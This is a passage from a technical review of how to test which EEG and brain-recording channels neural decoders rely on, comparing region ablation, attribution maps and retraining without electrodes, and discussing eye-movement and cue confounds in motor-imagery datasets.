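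Someone building a device also needs to know how the model reacts to the replacement itself. If the amplifier sends zeros when an electrode fails, zeros are the right test, and a loss like BrainOmni's 12.8 points could realistically occur in use. The device could avoid most of that loss by detecting the failed channels and leaving them out of the input.

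## Region ablation: testing reliance on the expected sensors

Comparing two disruptions of the same network avoids many of the problems of interpreting a single loss. In region ablation, the researcher disrupts first the primary region, where physiology places the task signal, and then the control region, without retraining the network. The result for each region $R$ is the loss of balanced accuracy:

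$$L_R = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{intact}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{R\ \text{disrupted}}$$

If the network relies on the expected sensors, $L_{\text{primary}}$ should clearly exceed $L_{\text{control}}$.

Region ablation doesn't use an attribution map, so it can independently check whether the network relies on the expected sensors when a plausible map highlights them. Comparing the result with ablation of a control region corrects for the network's reaction to an unusual input only to the extent that ablating either region causes the same reaction. Researchers have to fix both regions beforehand, because otherwise they could look at the losses and redraw the regions until the difference looked right.

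### Losses in six networks

Širca and colleagues zeroed each of the two regions in the inputs to EEGNet and five foundation models, and tested the networks on people who were not in the training data. Averaged over eight datasets, every network's performance fell more when the primary region was zeroed (9.2 to 15.4 percentage points) than when the control region was (2.9 to 8.2). The averages include two further movement datasets on which most networks lost more from zeroing the control region, probably because of eye movements. Without those two, LaBraM's average loss rises from 9.2 to 11.4 points for the primary region and falls from 4.3 to 3.1 for the control region.

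The table gives the foundation models' losses on the five tasks that also have attribution maps. Each cell shows the primary loss, then the control loss, and a negative number is a gain.

| Network | Executed movement | Motor imagery | P300 | Eyes open or closed | Seizures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | 32.3 / 5.5 | 4.4 / 4.5 | 15.7 / 1.1 | 8.2 / 0.7 | 6.8 / 6.8 |
| NeuroRVQ | 25.7 / 4.4 | 6.9 / 3.6 | 17.6 / 2.3 | 7.4 / 3.8 | 20.1 / 6.7 |
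| REVE | 23.5 / 0.7 | 5.0 / 1.0 | 14.1 / 0.9 | 13.1 / −0.9 | 27.2 / 16.1 |
| BrainOmni | 24.7 / 6.0 | 5.9 / 4.5 | 7.5 / 5.2 | 25.8 / 13.2 | 16.7 / 0.3 |
| CBraMod | 25.1 / 9.7 | 13.4 / 7.3 | 14.6 / 3.6 | 19.3 / 19.3 | 25.6 / 8.6 |

The result is clearest for executed movement. The networks, including EEGNet, lost 23.5 to 32.3 points without the central and centroparietal electrodes, and 0.7 to 9.7 points without the control electrodes at the front and back of the head. The attribution maps for this task also peaked over the central electrodes, so they agree with the ablation results.

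Losses on different tasks are not directly comparable, because accuracy can only fall as far as chance. On executed movement, LaBraM's balanced accuracy was 0.620 against a chance level of 0.25, and it lost 87 per cent of that 37.0-point margin. On motor imagery, it lost 16 per cent of a 27.5-point margin. On the working-memory dataset, the best network reached only 0.603 against a chance level of 0.5, so the losses are too small to show much about either region.

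Širca and colleagues tested whether each network's losses differed from EEGNet's, but they report no test comparing primary with control losses. The missing test hardly matters where the two differ by 20 points, but where they differ by only one or two, we can't tell whether the difference would appear in other people.

### Region size and random groups

The regions also differ in size. The paper lists 23 primary and 15 control positions for movement and imagery, 7 and 16 for the P300, and 23 and 25 for the eyes task. No cap has all of these positions. The 62-electrode cap used for imagery and the P300 has about 21 primary and 12 control electrodes for imagery, and 6 and 8 for the P300.

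On the movement tasks, some of the larger loss from zeroing the primary region could come from zeroing more electrodes. Size can't explain the P300 result, because there the primary region is smaller than the control region. Zeroing its six electrodes lowered performance by 14.1 to 17.6 points for every network except BrainOmni, while zeroing the eight control electrodes lowered it by 0.4 to 3.6 points for the same networks.

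The P300's primary electrodes also belong to the control region for movement. Zeroing them together with the front of the head cost the executed-movement networks at most 9.7 points, so zeros at the back of the head do not do the same damage whatever the task. (The comparison is between separately fine-tuned networks on different recordings, so it is only a rough one.)

A stricter control would use many random groups of electrodes, each with as many members as the primary region. If $b$ of $R$ random groups cause a loss at least as large as the primary region's, then

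$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

estimates how often a group of that size would do as much damage by chance. With 99 groups, the smallest possible value is 0.01. The groups should also be compact, since scattered electrodes leave close neighbours in place.

Širca and colleagues ran two experiments that can be combined into a rough version of this control. For the four networks that accept fewer channels, they removed the primary region in one experiment and a random selection of about half of all electrodes in the other. Each cell gives the loss without the primary region, then the loss without the random half.

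| Network | Executed movement | Motor imagery | P300 | Eyes open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainOmni | 12.1 / 5.6 | 2.8 / 0.4 | 3.3 / 0.3 | 3.2 / 1.1 |
| LaBraM | 23.9 / 9.0 | 2.5 / 2.5 | 9.8 / 2.2 | 8.3 / 0.8 |
| NeuroRVQ | 16.3 / 18.8 | 4.6 / 2.6 | 10.1 / 3.7 | 8.0 / 1.4 |
| REVE | 17.6 / 10.0 | 4.0 / 1.5 | 7.9 / 0.2 | 11.0 / 8.7 |

On the P300, removing six posterior electrodes reduced performance more than removing 30 randomly chosen electrodes from all over the head. The 30 included three of the six posterior electrodes but left O1, Oz and O2 in place. This is the best evidence in the study that networks rely on the expected sensors, because the posterior group was a fifth the size of the random group and neither experiment put zeros into the input. The comparison still depends on a single random draw.

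Ablating a random half of the electrodes reduced NeuroRVQ's performance on executed movement more than ablating the whole primary region, even though the random half did not include C3 or C4. The network apparently gets useful information from many electrodes outside the region where physiologists would expect the signal.

### A central peak without much central reliance

On motor imagery, LaBraM's map had the expected central peak, but zeroing the primary region lowered balanced accuracy by 4.4 points, about the same as the 4.5 points for the control region. Removing the primary electrodes instead of zeroing them lowered it by only 2.5 points, to 0.750, even though this took out 21 of the 62 electrodes, including C3 and C4.

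Part of the 4.4-point loss came from the network's response to zeros, since the loss shrank to 2.5 points when the electrodes were removed instead. But that response doesn't explain why the loss was so small, because adding noise with about twice the signal's power to the same region also caused a loss of only 5.3 points. Since all three disruptions caused small losses, it is fairly safe to conclude that LaBraM can do without most of what these electrodes record.

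One reason may be redundancy. The primary region leaves out several electrodes near the motor cortex, such as FC3 and FC4 just in front of C3 and C4, and CP1 and CP2 just behind. Volume conduction carries the mu rhythm to all of them. If redundancy is the reason, ablation shows that the central electrodes are replaceable, but the intact network could still use them, as the map indicates.

LaBraM may also rely on signals from elsewhere, such as the eyes. Its map had some frontal relevance, and the control region includes the front of the head. If frontal relevance in a map reflected reliance on frontal electrodes, the networks that showed it should lose more when the control region is zeroed:

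| Network | Frontal relevance in the imagery map | Primary loss | Control loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | Yes | 12.1 | 1.7 |
| LaBraM | Yes | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| NeuroRVQ | Yes | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| CBraMod | No | 13.4 | 7.3 |
| REVE | No | 5.0 | 1.0 |

A reader could not have predicted the control losses from the maps. CBraMod lost the most even though its map had no frontal relevance, while EEGNet lost little even though its map showed some. This is a weak test, because the control region combines the front and back of the head and CBraMod is generally sensitive to zeroed inputs.

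Širca and colleagues report true removal only for the primary region, so the method's defining comparison, between the primary and control regions, can be made only with zeros and added noise. Removing the control region too would help to settle whether LaBraM's 4.5 points reflect lost information or a reaction to zeros.

### How redundancy hides reliance

A small calculation shows how much redundancy can hide. Let $s = +1$ for the right hand and $-1$ for the left, and let two channels record

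$$x_1 = s + n_1, \qquad x_2 = s + n_2$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are independent normal noise with variance 1. A model averages the channels and decides by the sign. The noise in the average has variance 1/2, so the accuracy is $\Phi(\sqrt{2}) = 92.1$ per cent, where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

With $x_2$ set to zero, the sign depends on $x_1$ alone and accuracy is $\Phi(1) = 84.1$ per cent. With both set to zero, accuracy is at chance. Zeroing either channel therefore lowers accuracy by 8.0 points, while zeroing both lowers it by 42.1, far more than the two separate losses combined.

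Now suppose that $x_1$ lies in the primary region and $x_2$ in the control region. All the model's accuracy comes from these two channels, but ablating either region alone lowers accuracy by only 8.0 points, which might look like weak reliance on each. Zeroing $x_2$ lowers accuracy by 8.0 points if $x_1$ is intact and by 34.1 points if $x_1$ has already been zeroed. Ablating a single region measures only the smaller loss.

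A researcher can detect this by disrupting both regions together, or by disrupting everything except one region. In the example, keeping only $x_1$ leaves 84.1 per cent, which shows that the channel is nearly sufficient even though losing it costs little. Applied to LaBraM, the test would show how well the network classifies imagined movement from the central electrodes alone. A small primary loss combined with good accuracy from the primary electrodes would point to redundancy, and poor accuracy from them would point to reliance elsewhere. (Keeping one region means disrupting most of the input, so this test is more exposed to off-distribution effects than ordinary region ablation.)

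### Equal losses on the eyes task

CBraMod's map for the eyes task had more relevance at the back of the head than in the middle. Yet zeroing the primary region (the front and back of the head) lowered the model's score by 19.3 points, and so did zeroing the control region (the frontal and central electrodes between them). The control region is somewhat larger here, with about 23 electrodes against 17.

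The zeros themselves may have caused the drop, and CBraMod's design rules out the removal test that could show this. But the network lost only 5.0 points when 31 of its 64 channels were zeroed at random, so zeros do not always cause a large drop. The network may need some signal from both regions, with enough redundancy within each to tolerate scattered gaps. Alternatively, a large block of flat channels may disrupt it in a way that scattered ones do not, because it works out each channel's position partly from the surrounding channels. Replacing each region's signals with signals from the same region in other trials would help distinguish these explanations, since it leaves no flat block.

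BrainOmni is easier to interpret because it can run with fewer channels, which allows a region to be removed instead of zeroed. On this task, it lost 25.8 points when the primary region was zeroed but only 3.2 when it was removed, so the zeros caused nearly all of the apparent reliance on that region.

For this task, the random removal happened to include seven of the nine posterior electrodes, among them O1, Oz and O2, where the alpha rhythm of closed eyes is strong. LaBraM, NeuroRVQ and BrainOmni lost only 0.8 to 1.4 points without those seven and 24 others. They lost 3.2 to 8.3 points when all nine posterior electrodes and the eight anterior ones were removed. The alpha rhythm is strong enough to reach the electrodes that remained after the random removal, so the networks may have used it from there. They may also have used blinks, which six of the eight anterior electrodes could still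 record. Removing the primary region can't show which signal the networks need because it combines the anterior and posterior electrodes, but removing each group separately would.

### When both losses end at chance

Zeroing either region lowered LaBraM's balanced accuracy on seizures by 6.8 points, from 0.568 to 0.500, which is the score of a network that gives every recording the same answer. Zeroing a random set of channels lowered it by the same amount, but removing the primary region raised it by 0.9 points. Zeros in any channels probably pushed the network towards one answer, so the losses do not show which electrodes it relied on.

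The same thing happened on a sleep dataset with only two channels, where all six networks fell to chance when either channel was zeroed. The frontal channel served as the primary region because slow waves in deep sleep are strongest at the front of the head. The other channel ran from the parietal to the occipital electrodes. The networks could need both channels, but the losses would also be equal if any flat channel made them fail.

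On a second sleep dataset with four channels, accuracy stayed above chance, and four of the six networks lost more accuracy without the occipital channel than without the frontal one. LaBraM lost 43.0 points without the occipital channel and 25.9 without the frontal one. With one electrode in each region, the test can show little about where on the head the networks find their information. Širca and colleagues leave both sleep datasets out of their averages.

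A paper should therefore report the remaining accuracy beside each loss in accuracy. Two equal losses mean something different when the remaining accuracy is 0.628, as for CBraMod on the eyes task, than when it is 0.500.

### Maps redrawn without the primary signal

If a network relies on a region, a faithful map should change when that region's signal is lost. Širca and colleagues tested this on REVE and NeuroRVQ by replacing every primary channel with amplitude-matched noise and recomputing the maps for four tasks.

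On the two movement tasks, relevance moved towards neighbouring motor electrodes. This fits the redundancy explanation, in which the networks would then use sensors that carry a weaker copy of the same rhythm. The P300 maps stayed posterior, and the maps for the eyes task changed less than the movement maps.

They also added white noise to every channel. As the noise grew, the movement maps became more diffuse. The maps for executed movement kept a central focus, while those for imagery gained frontal relevance. Blink signals are much larger than the mu rhythm, so the networks might rely on eye signals instead when noise masks the rhythm. The attribution scores may also be noisier simply because the input is.

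Like the study's other maps, these cover only correct and confident trials, selected separately for each condition. If the replacement destroyed all the useful information in a two-class task, the network would still be right on about half the trials by chance. The software would then draw a map from the most confident of these trials, showing how the network arrives at a confident guess. That map could even keep its original shape, which a reader might take as a sign that the network still had useful information.

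Comparing the maps for the same trials before and after replacement would remove this problem. It would also help to know how accurate the networks were with the noise in place, which the researchers do not report.

### Cortical regions in intracranial recordings

Intracranial electrodes record more local signals, so ablating a region comes closer to ablating part of the brain's activity. Ho, Villalobos and colleagues (*Visual Semantic Decoding of Electrocorticography from Video Stimuli using End-to-End Deep Learning*, 2026) recorded from the surface of the cortex in 17 people with epilepsy while they watched videos. A transformer trained separately for each person classified short clips by whether they showed mainly a face, text or a landscape. Mean balanced accuracy reached 0.594 with recordings 900 milliseconds long, compared with 0.333 for chance.

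To measure a region's importance, the researchers replaced its channels with the same channels from a randomly chosen trial of another class. Replacing the early visual areas V2 to V4 lowered balanced accuracy by 14.3 points for 500-millisecond recordings and by 17.4 points at the peak. The other regions lost less:

| Region | Participants with electrodes there | Typical loss, in points |
|---|---|---|
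| Early visual cortex (V2–V4) | 10 | 15.3 (after 700 ms) |
| Lateral temporal cortex | 17 | 6.5 (after 400 ms) |
| Ventral visual stream | 11 | 5.7 |
| Motion area MT+ and its neighbours | 11 | 5.0 |
| Primary visual cortex (V1) | 7 | 4.1 |
| Inferior parietal cortex | 17 | 2.0 |

The number of electrodes does not explain this order. Replacing the V2 to V4 electrodes hurt performance more than replacing those in the lateral temporal cortex, although V2 to V4 had an average of 8.5 electrodes per person and the lateral temporal cortex had 17. V1 is harder to judge because the seven participants with electrodes there averaged fewer than five each. Ho and colleagues suggest that V1's low score may reflect this limited coverage.

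The study has no designated control region. The motor, auditory and some frontal channels would have been natural controls, but the researchers discarded them before training. Ablating the frontal and parietal regions they kept had weak effects, so these regions partly serve as controls.

Taking the replacement from another class makes the losses larger than those from merely destroying information. In the two-channel example, replacing $x_2$ with the same channel from an opposite-class trial makes the two signals cancel:

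| What replaces $x_2$ | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 84.1% | 8.0 |
| The channel from any other trial | 71.1% | 21.1 |
| The channel from a trial of the opposite class | 50.0% | 42.1 |

In the last row, the model loses all its accuracy even though $x_1$ is intact and would be enough for 84.1 per cent. With three classes, the false evidence may not cancel the true evidence exactly, but it still counts against the right answer. The losses in the study therefore reflect both reliance on a region's information and damage from misleading information, so their order is more trustworthy than their size.

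Ho and colleagues warn that a region with a score near zero may still contribute through its interactions with others. They also note that faces, text and landscapes differ in contrast, spatial structure and motion. Strong reliance on early visual cortex is consistent with a network that distinguishes the clips by these features, so the losses are not evidence of where the brain represents the categories' meaning.

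The same researchers also disrupted one property of the signal in every channel, rather than the whole signal in one region. Scrambling the phase, which changes the waveform but keeps the power at each frequency, lowered accuracy by about 4 points. Replacing each channel with a constant of the same average strength lowered it by about 21 points. They conclude that the networks mainly used spectral power. The 21-point drop may overstate the loss of information, because a constant is a very unusual input for a network trained on rapid oscillations, but this concern doesn't apply to the small effect of scrambling the phase.

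### Raising activity in a region

Researchers can also strengthen a region's signal and see whether the output moves in the predicted direction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *NEURONS++* with a network that reconstructs images and videos from fMRI. They raised the activity of brain areas that respond to faces to a high value, reduced the activity of all other voxels to a tenth of its original level, and reconstructed the images again. They then did the same with areas that respond to places. An image classifier scored how much each reconstruction looked like a face or a place.

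| Region raised | Change in face score | Change in place score |
|---|---|---|
| Face areas | +0.332 | −0.164 |
| Place areas | −0.166 | +0.143 |

Here each region is the control for the other. Both interventions produce very unusual inputs, but a general reaction to such inputs would probably have moved the scores the same way in both rows. The scores moved in opposite directions, as physiology predicts. EEG researchers could use the same design with two tasks and two regions, ablating each region in the network for each task.

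The effect was stronger for faces than for places. It recurred in all three participants from another dataset, but some changes had the wrong sign in two additional participants from the original dataset. Wang and colleagues describe the intervention as deliberately strong and do not treat the numbers as a measure of how much each region normally contributes. This caution is right, because the experiment shows that activity in the face areas can drive the reconstruction, but ablation is needed to test whether ordinary reconstructions rely on those areas. Wang and colleagues also ablated regions and concluded from the results that the network's encoder is sensitive to cortical areas relevant to the image.

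### Training without the region

Some studies leave a region out before training, which tests something different. For *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026) recorded about 49 hours of EEG from one person who read stories one word at a time. They trained networks to match each stretch of EEG with a language model's representation of the word on the screen. They scored the networks by how often the right word was among the top ten candidates, minus the rate for shuffled predictions.

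The researchers had already varied the font, size and colour at random. To test further how much of this depended on seeing the word's shape, they compared models using all 19 electrodes with models using 15, leaving out O1, O2, T5 and T6 at the back and lower sides of the head. An earlier study had traced the decoding of silent reading to visual areas, so they had a reason to leave out these electrodes that was independent of their own results.

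Without the four electrodes, the word-level score fell by about a third, while the models tracked the story's context as well as before. The researchers trained new models on the remaining 15 electrodes, so the drop estimates how much information the other four added, not how much a 19-electrode model relies on them. The experiment compared only these two layouts. Removing four electrodes elsewhere would show how much of the drop comes from having fewer sensors.

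The remaining two thirds could still come from the visual system. Suppose a visual source reaches O1 with strength 1 and Pz, further forward, with strength 0.5, and each channel adds noise with variance 1. O1 alone would give 84.1 per cent accuracy on a two-way choice. A new model trained on Pz alone would still reach $\Phi(0.5) = 69.1$ per cent, using only signal from the visual source. Marquardt and colleagues therefore call the removal "no perfect ablation of visual signal".

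This leakage also affects test-time ablation of scalp EEG. When the sensors in the primary region are zeroed, part of the signal from the brain area beneath them remains in the control region. Performance could therefore drop when the control region is ablated even if the network uses only the expected brain source.

In the intracranial study, surgeons had placed few or no electrodes over the early visual areas in some participants, which created a natural version of training without a region. Median accuracy with 500-millisecond recordings was 0.619 for the nine people with at least five electrodes in V1 to V4, and 0.423 for the other eight. One participant with no electrodes there reached 0.538. So networks that receive signals from the early visual areas rely heavily on them, but a network trained without those signals can sometimes get enough information from other areas.

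## Motor imagery: plausible maps and models that use the eyes

Širca and colleagues left two movement datasets out of their attribution maps because they suspected eye movements. Both datasets come from PhysioNet, a public archive of medical recordings. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues made attribution maps for LaBraM on some of the same recordings, and a third group tested networks whose input never included the moment the cue appears. The three groups used different kinds of evidence to examine whether networks that seem to decode movement use something else.

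### Cues, eyes and electrodes

In a typical motor-imagery trial, a person looks at a cross on a screen until an arrow shows which movement to imagine. *Review of the BCI Competition IV* describes a version in which the arrow appears two seconds after the cross and stays for 1.25 seconds. The person imagines the movement until the cross disappears, four seconds after the arrow appears. The arrow points left for the left hand, right for the right hand, down for the feet and up for the tongue. In the PhysioNet experiment, a target appears on one side of the screen, and the person clenches the fist on that side or imagines doing so. People tend to look at whatever has just appeared, so the instruction can move their eyes in a direction that matches the label.

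The front of the eye is electrically positive relative to the back. When the eyes turn left, the voltage rises at electrodes on the left of the forehead, such as AF7 and F7, and falls at AF8 and F8 on the right. Looking right reverses the pattern. Volume conduction carries a weaker copy back to the temporal electrodes and beyond. A network could therefore infer the instructed hand by comparing the two sides of the forehead, without any signal from the motor cortex. This comparison is fairly easy. *EEGEyeNet* (2021), a dataset of EEG recorded with eye tracking, lists telling left from right eye movements as the simplest task in its benchmark.

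*Human-AI Teaming Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes signs of such eye movements in a widely used motor-imagery dataset with the same four classes. Electrodes beside the eyes recorded different voltages for different classes in the first second after the cue, most clearly for the tongue and feet. The paper suggests that people blinked and glanced towards the tip of the arrow.

Eye movements also change brain activity, because the cortex controls them and visual areas respond when the image on the retina shifts. *EEG-based Decoding of Selective Visual Attention in Superimposed Videos* (2024) points out that even electrodes over the back of the head therefore still pick up responses to eye movements, and that regression may not remove all of the eye signal.

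Researchers disagree about how much this matters for published results. Bibián and colleagues found that eye and head movements could affect the classification of reaching movements, and speculated that several earlier studies had the same problem. Ofner, Pereira and colleagues (2022), in *Comment on "On the Extraction of Purely Motor EEG Neural Correlates"*, agreed with the general warning but doubted that it applied to their own experiment.

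### Five runs of LaBraM

Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues fine-tuned LaBraM to tell left from right, pooling trials in which people clenched a fist with trials in which they only imagined it. They held out about a tenth of the 106 people for testing. Two of five training runs exceeded 70 per cent balanced accuracy on the held-out people, and the best reached 75.0 per cent. The other three stayed close to chance, as did networks trained from scratch or with the pre-trained layers frozen.

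In the maps from failed runs, relevance concentrated around the eyes, at electrodes such as Fp1, Fp2, AF7 and AF8. In those from successful runs, it lay mostly on one side of the head, over frontal and temporal electrodes. Across all 15 runs, including those trained from scratch and those with frozen layers, relevance at FT7 on the left had a rank correlation of 0.825 with test accuracy. Most of these runs were near chance, however, so much of the ranking depends on small differences in accuracy. The researchers call the reliance on eye signals "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

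They suggest that the failed runs overfitted to eye movements that the on-screen targets provoked, but this explanation is incomplete. The eye has the same polarity in everyone, so a network that had learned to associate a leftward glance with the left fist should have worked on new people, as long as they glanced at the targets too. The failed runs may instead have memorised individual blinks in the training data, or their output may vary with any large signal at the forehead. The published maps don't show which of these explanations is right, because they come from test trials, on which the output had little to do with the label. Maps of the training trials would be more informative.

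Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues also suspect that even an accurate network may use brain activity that controls the eyes. The outermost temporal electrodes lie farther from the hand area than from areas that Gordon and colleagues linked to eye movements in 2023. But an electrode's position is weak evidence about the source of its signal, and the temporal electrodes also sit above jaw muscles.

Because the sign of the relevance flipped between runs, the researchers interpreted only its magnitude. This loses useful information on a left-right task, where the sign could show whether a signal on one side of the head counted towards the left fist or the right. The researchers warn that such maps remain inherently ambiguous and that judging them by eye risks subjective bias.

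They did check that LRP was faithful to the best run, using a deletion test on 596 trials. The model outputs a single number whose sign decides the hand, so they measured how far ten deletions moved it towards the opposite answer:

| Order of deletion | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Each trial's own LRP map | 0.80 |
| Each trial's own gradient times input map | 0.34 |
| One average LRP map for all trials | 0.39 |
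| One average gradient times input map for all trials | 0.10 |
| Random | 0.05 |

Random deletion is an easy baseline to beat because it removes evidence for both hands, while the single-trial maps use the scores' signs to select evidence for the chosen hand. Gradient times input is a fairer comparison, since its maps also have signs, and LRP still did more than twice as well. This is good evidence that the LRP maps identify electrodes that the best run's output depends on. But a deletion test would give the same result whether the signal at those electrodes came from the eyes, a muscle or the hand area.

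### Training without the suspected electrodes

To follow up their suspicion, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues selected ten electrodes, five on the left (T7, T9, FT7, FC5 and C5) and their counterparts on the right. They then fine-tuned 20 new models in each of three conditions:

| Electrodes available | Mean balanced accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 | 66.4% | 11.6 |
| Only the ten | 63.5% | 12.0 |
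| All except the ten | 58.4% | 9.9 |

Leaving out the ten electrodes lowered the median from 73.6 to 53.0 per cent (p = 0.028). Runs vary widely because training tends either to succeed or to fail, so leaving out the electrodes mainly made success rarer. The published test statistic implies that a random run with all electrodes beat one without the ten about 70 per cent of the time.

The ten electrodes evidently carry most of what LaBraM usually learns from these recordings. But every condition involved new training, so the experiment doesn't measure what the original five models relied on. It also doesn't isolate signals from the eyes, because C5 and C6 are next to C3 and C4 and also pick up rhythms from the hand areas.

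The result counts slightly against the simplest eye-movement explanation, that the models used the voltage of the eyeballs. That voltage is larger at AF7, AF8, F7 and F8, which were still available, so losing the ten electrodes should have done little harm. A source nearer the temples fits better, such as the cortex that controls the eyes or face, the edge of the hand area, or muscle. The researchers did not try leaving out ten other electrodes, such as those around C3 and C4, which would have shown whether the suspected ones matter more than others.

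In another study of the same recordings, *Towards Optimising EEG Decoding using Post-hoc Explanations and Domain Knowledge*, Rajpura and Meena (2024) trained a separate network for each of 16 people, again pooling real and imagined fist movements. Accuracy averaged 72.6 per cent with all 64 electrodes and 70.9 per cent with 21 electrodes near the motor cortex, where the signal is expected. The difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell to 66.6 per cent with the 17 electrodes that Grad-CAM ranked highest.

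Rajpura and Meena chose people on whom the 64-electrode network did at least 10 points better than chance. This slightly favors that network, so its true lead over the network using the 21 motor electrodes may be even smaller than the measured gap. They also filtered the recordings to 8 to 30 Hz, which removes most of the slow voltage from eye movements. Their Grad-CAM maps for the two sets of electrodes looked very different despite the similar accuracy. Networks can classify these trials from the motor electrodes alone, but a network given all 64 may not rely on them.

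### Region losses on the PhysioNet data

Širca and colleagues used PhysioNet recordings from 103 people and classified four movements instead of two, so chance was 25 per cent. They treated real and imagined movement as separate tasks. The table shows how many points of balanced accuracy each network lost when the researchers zeroed either the primary region, over the motor cortex, or the control region, at the front and back of the head.

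| Network | Imagery, primary | Imagery, control | Execution, primary | Execution, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 2.3 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| CBraMod | 6.5 | 7.0 | 13.5 | 9.2 |
| LaBraM | 2.4 | 8.3 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| NeuroRVQ | 2.7 | 7.8 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| REVE | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| BrainOmni | 7.2 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 7.7 |

On imagery, all six networks lost more from zeroing the control region than from zeroing the primary region, and on executed movement three of the six did. Region size can't explain this, because the control region is slightly smaller, with about 15 electrodes on this cap compared with about 17 in the primary region. CBraMod's half-point difference on imagery is too small to interpret, but LaBraM lost more than three times as much from zeroing the control region as from zeroing the primary one.

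LaBraM relied little on the motor electrodes for imagery and for one of the two executed-movement datasets. When Širca and colleagues removed the primary region instead of zeroing it, LaBraM lost 0.8 points on imagery and 0.5 on that executed-movement dataset, but 23.9 points on the other.

The control losses are harder to attribute to the eyes, because the control region combines forehead electrodes, which record eye movements, with electrodes over the visual cortex, which pick up responses to the target on the screen. The random-deletion experiment zeroed 31 electrodes, including five of the control region's seven posterior electrodes but only two of its eight anterior ones. LaBraM lost 4.7 points on imagery in that experiment, compared with 8.3 when the 15 control electrodes were zeroed, which suggests that it relies more on the forehead than on the back of the head. The evidence is weak,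 because a network can compensate more easily for scattered gaps. EEGNet and REVE also lost less from the random deletion, but the other three networks lost more.

The primary region has a different problem, because it includes T7 to T10, the outermost temporal electrodes, which Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues suspect carry eye-related activity. If a network used that activity, the drop in performance from ablating the region would look like reliance on the motor region.

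The two studies' results also conflict for those temporal electrodes. Training usually failed when Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues left out the ten electrodes. Six of them (T7 to T10, C5 and C6) belong to the primary region, yet LaBraM lost less than one point when Širca and colleagues removed that whole region. The useful signal may be concentrated at the other four, FT7, FT8, FC5 and FC6. Or the models may differ, since one study trained LaBraM on two classes and the other on four. Removing the ten electrodes from the models that Širca and colleagues trained would help distinguish these explanations.

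### A central peak with frontal relevance

The maps for the motor-imagery recordings from Korean University look plausible but raise the same suspicion. Those of NeuroRVQ, LaBraM and EEGNet have the expected central peak and would pass a check for that alone, but they also show frontal relevance. These networks may be using eye movements or cancelling blinks, and region ablation could not distinguish between the two.

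The arrow that cues the imagery is another possible influence. In these recordings, it appears at the start of four seconds of imagery, and Širca and colleagues used four-second trials. If their trials cover that period, the networks' input also included the brain's response to the arrow.

### Moving the window past the cue

In *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models*, Trocellier, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks exploit that response. Alonso-Valerdi, Sepulveda and Ramírez-Mendoza (2015), in *Perception and Cognition of Cues Used in Synchronous Brain–Computer Interfaces*, had already examined how cues alter EEG patterns in imagery tasks, but Trocellier and colleagues asked how much the cues raise accuracy. They used the Korean University recordings and a second dataset, from Dreyer and colleagues, with 85 people and 27 electrodes around the motor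 cortex.

They kept the cues unchanged but varied which part of each trial the classifiers received. One window began when the arrow appeared and the other half a second later. Both windows were four seconds long for the Dreyer data and three for the Korean data. They trained separate models on each window to distinguish left-hand from right-hand imagery.

The classifiers were REVE, the convolutional network DeepConvNet, and a standard method that combines common spatial patterns (CSP) with linear discriminant analysis (LDA). CSP finds weighted sums of the channels whose power differs most between the two hands, and LDA then draws a linear boundary between the classes. The table shows how many points of accuracy each classifier gained or lost when the window included the arrow's appearance.

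| Classifier | Training data | Dreyer | Korean University |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConvNet | Other people | +12.6 | +5.4 |
| REVE | Other people | +8.9 | +5.3 |
| CSP and LDA | Other people | −3.2 | −3.3 |
| CSP and LDA | Same person | −0.1 | −2.6 |

Both networks gained on both datasets, while the standard method, CSP, gained nothing, partly because it averages power over the whole window and so can't respond to a brief event. But the researchers also filtered CSP's input to 8 to 30 Hz, which removes most of the slow voltage that follows a visual cue, and gave the networks 0.5 to 40 Hz. They acknowledge that the difference in filtering could explain some of the difference in results. Training DeepConvNet on the narrower band would show how much it explains.

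The attribution maps changed with the time window. On the Dreyer data with the arrow included, DeepConvNet's saliency peaked 0.19 seconds after the arrow appeared, where a single time point held 0.62 per cent of the total, compared with 0.1 per cent if it were spread evenly over the window's 1,000 points. Saliency was highest at electrodes P3 and P4, over the parietal cortex, with 18.2 and 12.0 per cent. When the window began later, C3 and C4 scored highest and the saliency spread over the whole trial, as one would expect from a weakened mu rhythm. Integrated gradients and DeepLift gave similar patterns.

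The shift was smaller on the Korean data, but in the same direction. REVE's maps also had peaks about one second apart, which probably come from the way it cuts recordings into one-second patches rather than from brain events.

Trocellier and colleagues then looked for the cue response directly in the recordings, without a network. They averaged the trials for each hand and found that the voltage differed between left and right arrows about 0.2 seconds after the cue in the Dreyer data and about 0.1 seconds after it in the Korean data. The difference was larger in people whose accuracy had changed most with the window. This evidence supports the maps and doesn't depend on an attribution method.

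Removing P3, Pz and P4, the electrodes that the map highlighted, left most of the bias in place. DeepConvNet still reached 84.3 per cent on the Dreyer data with the arrow included, 9.2 points more than the 75.1 per cent it reached without the arrow. Volume conduction probably carries the cue response to the remaining electrodes.

Since each window had its own trained models, the gain measures how much useful information the first half-second adds. To measure how much a trained network relies on that half-second, one could replace only that part of the recording with the same half-second from other trials. The later window may also contain visual cues. In the Dreyer experiment, a feedback bar is on the screen from 1.25 seconds. In the usual form of this protocol, the bar grows towards the side of the instructed hand, and people may follow it with their eyes.

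The cue's position probably matters too. Trocellier and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a linear classifier distinguished left from right cues with 88.75 per cent accuracy when the cues appeared on one side of the screen, and 74.25 per cent when they appeared in the centre. The PhysioNet targets appear on one side, so those recordings may be especially affected.

### Separating the hand from the eyes

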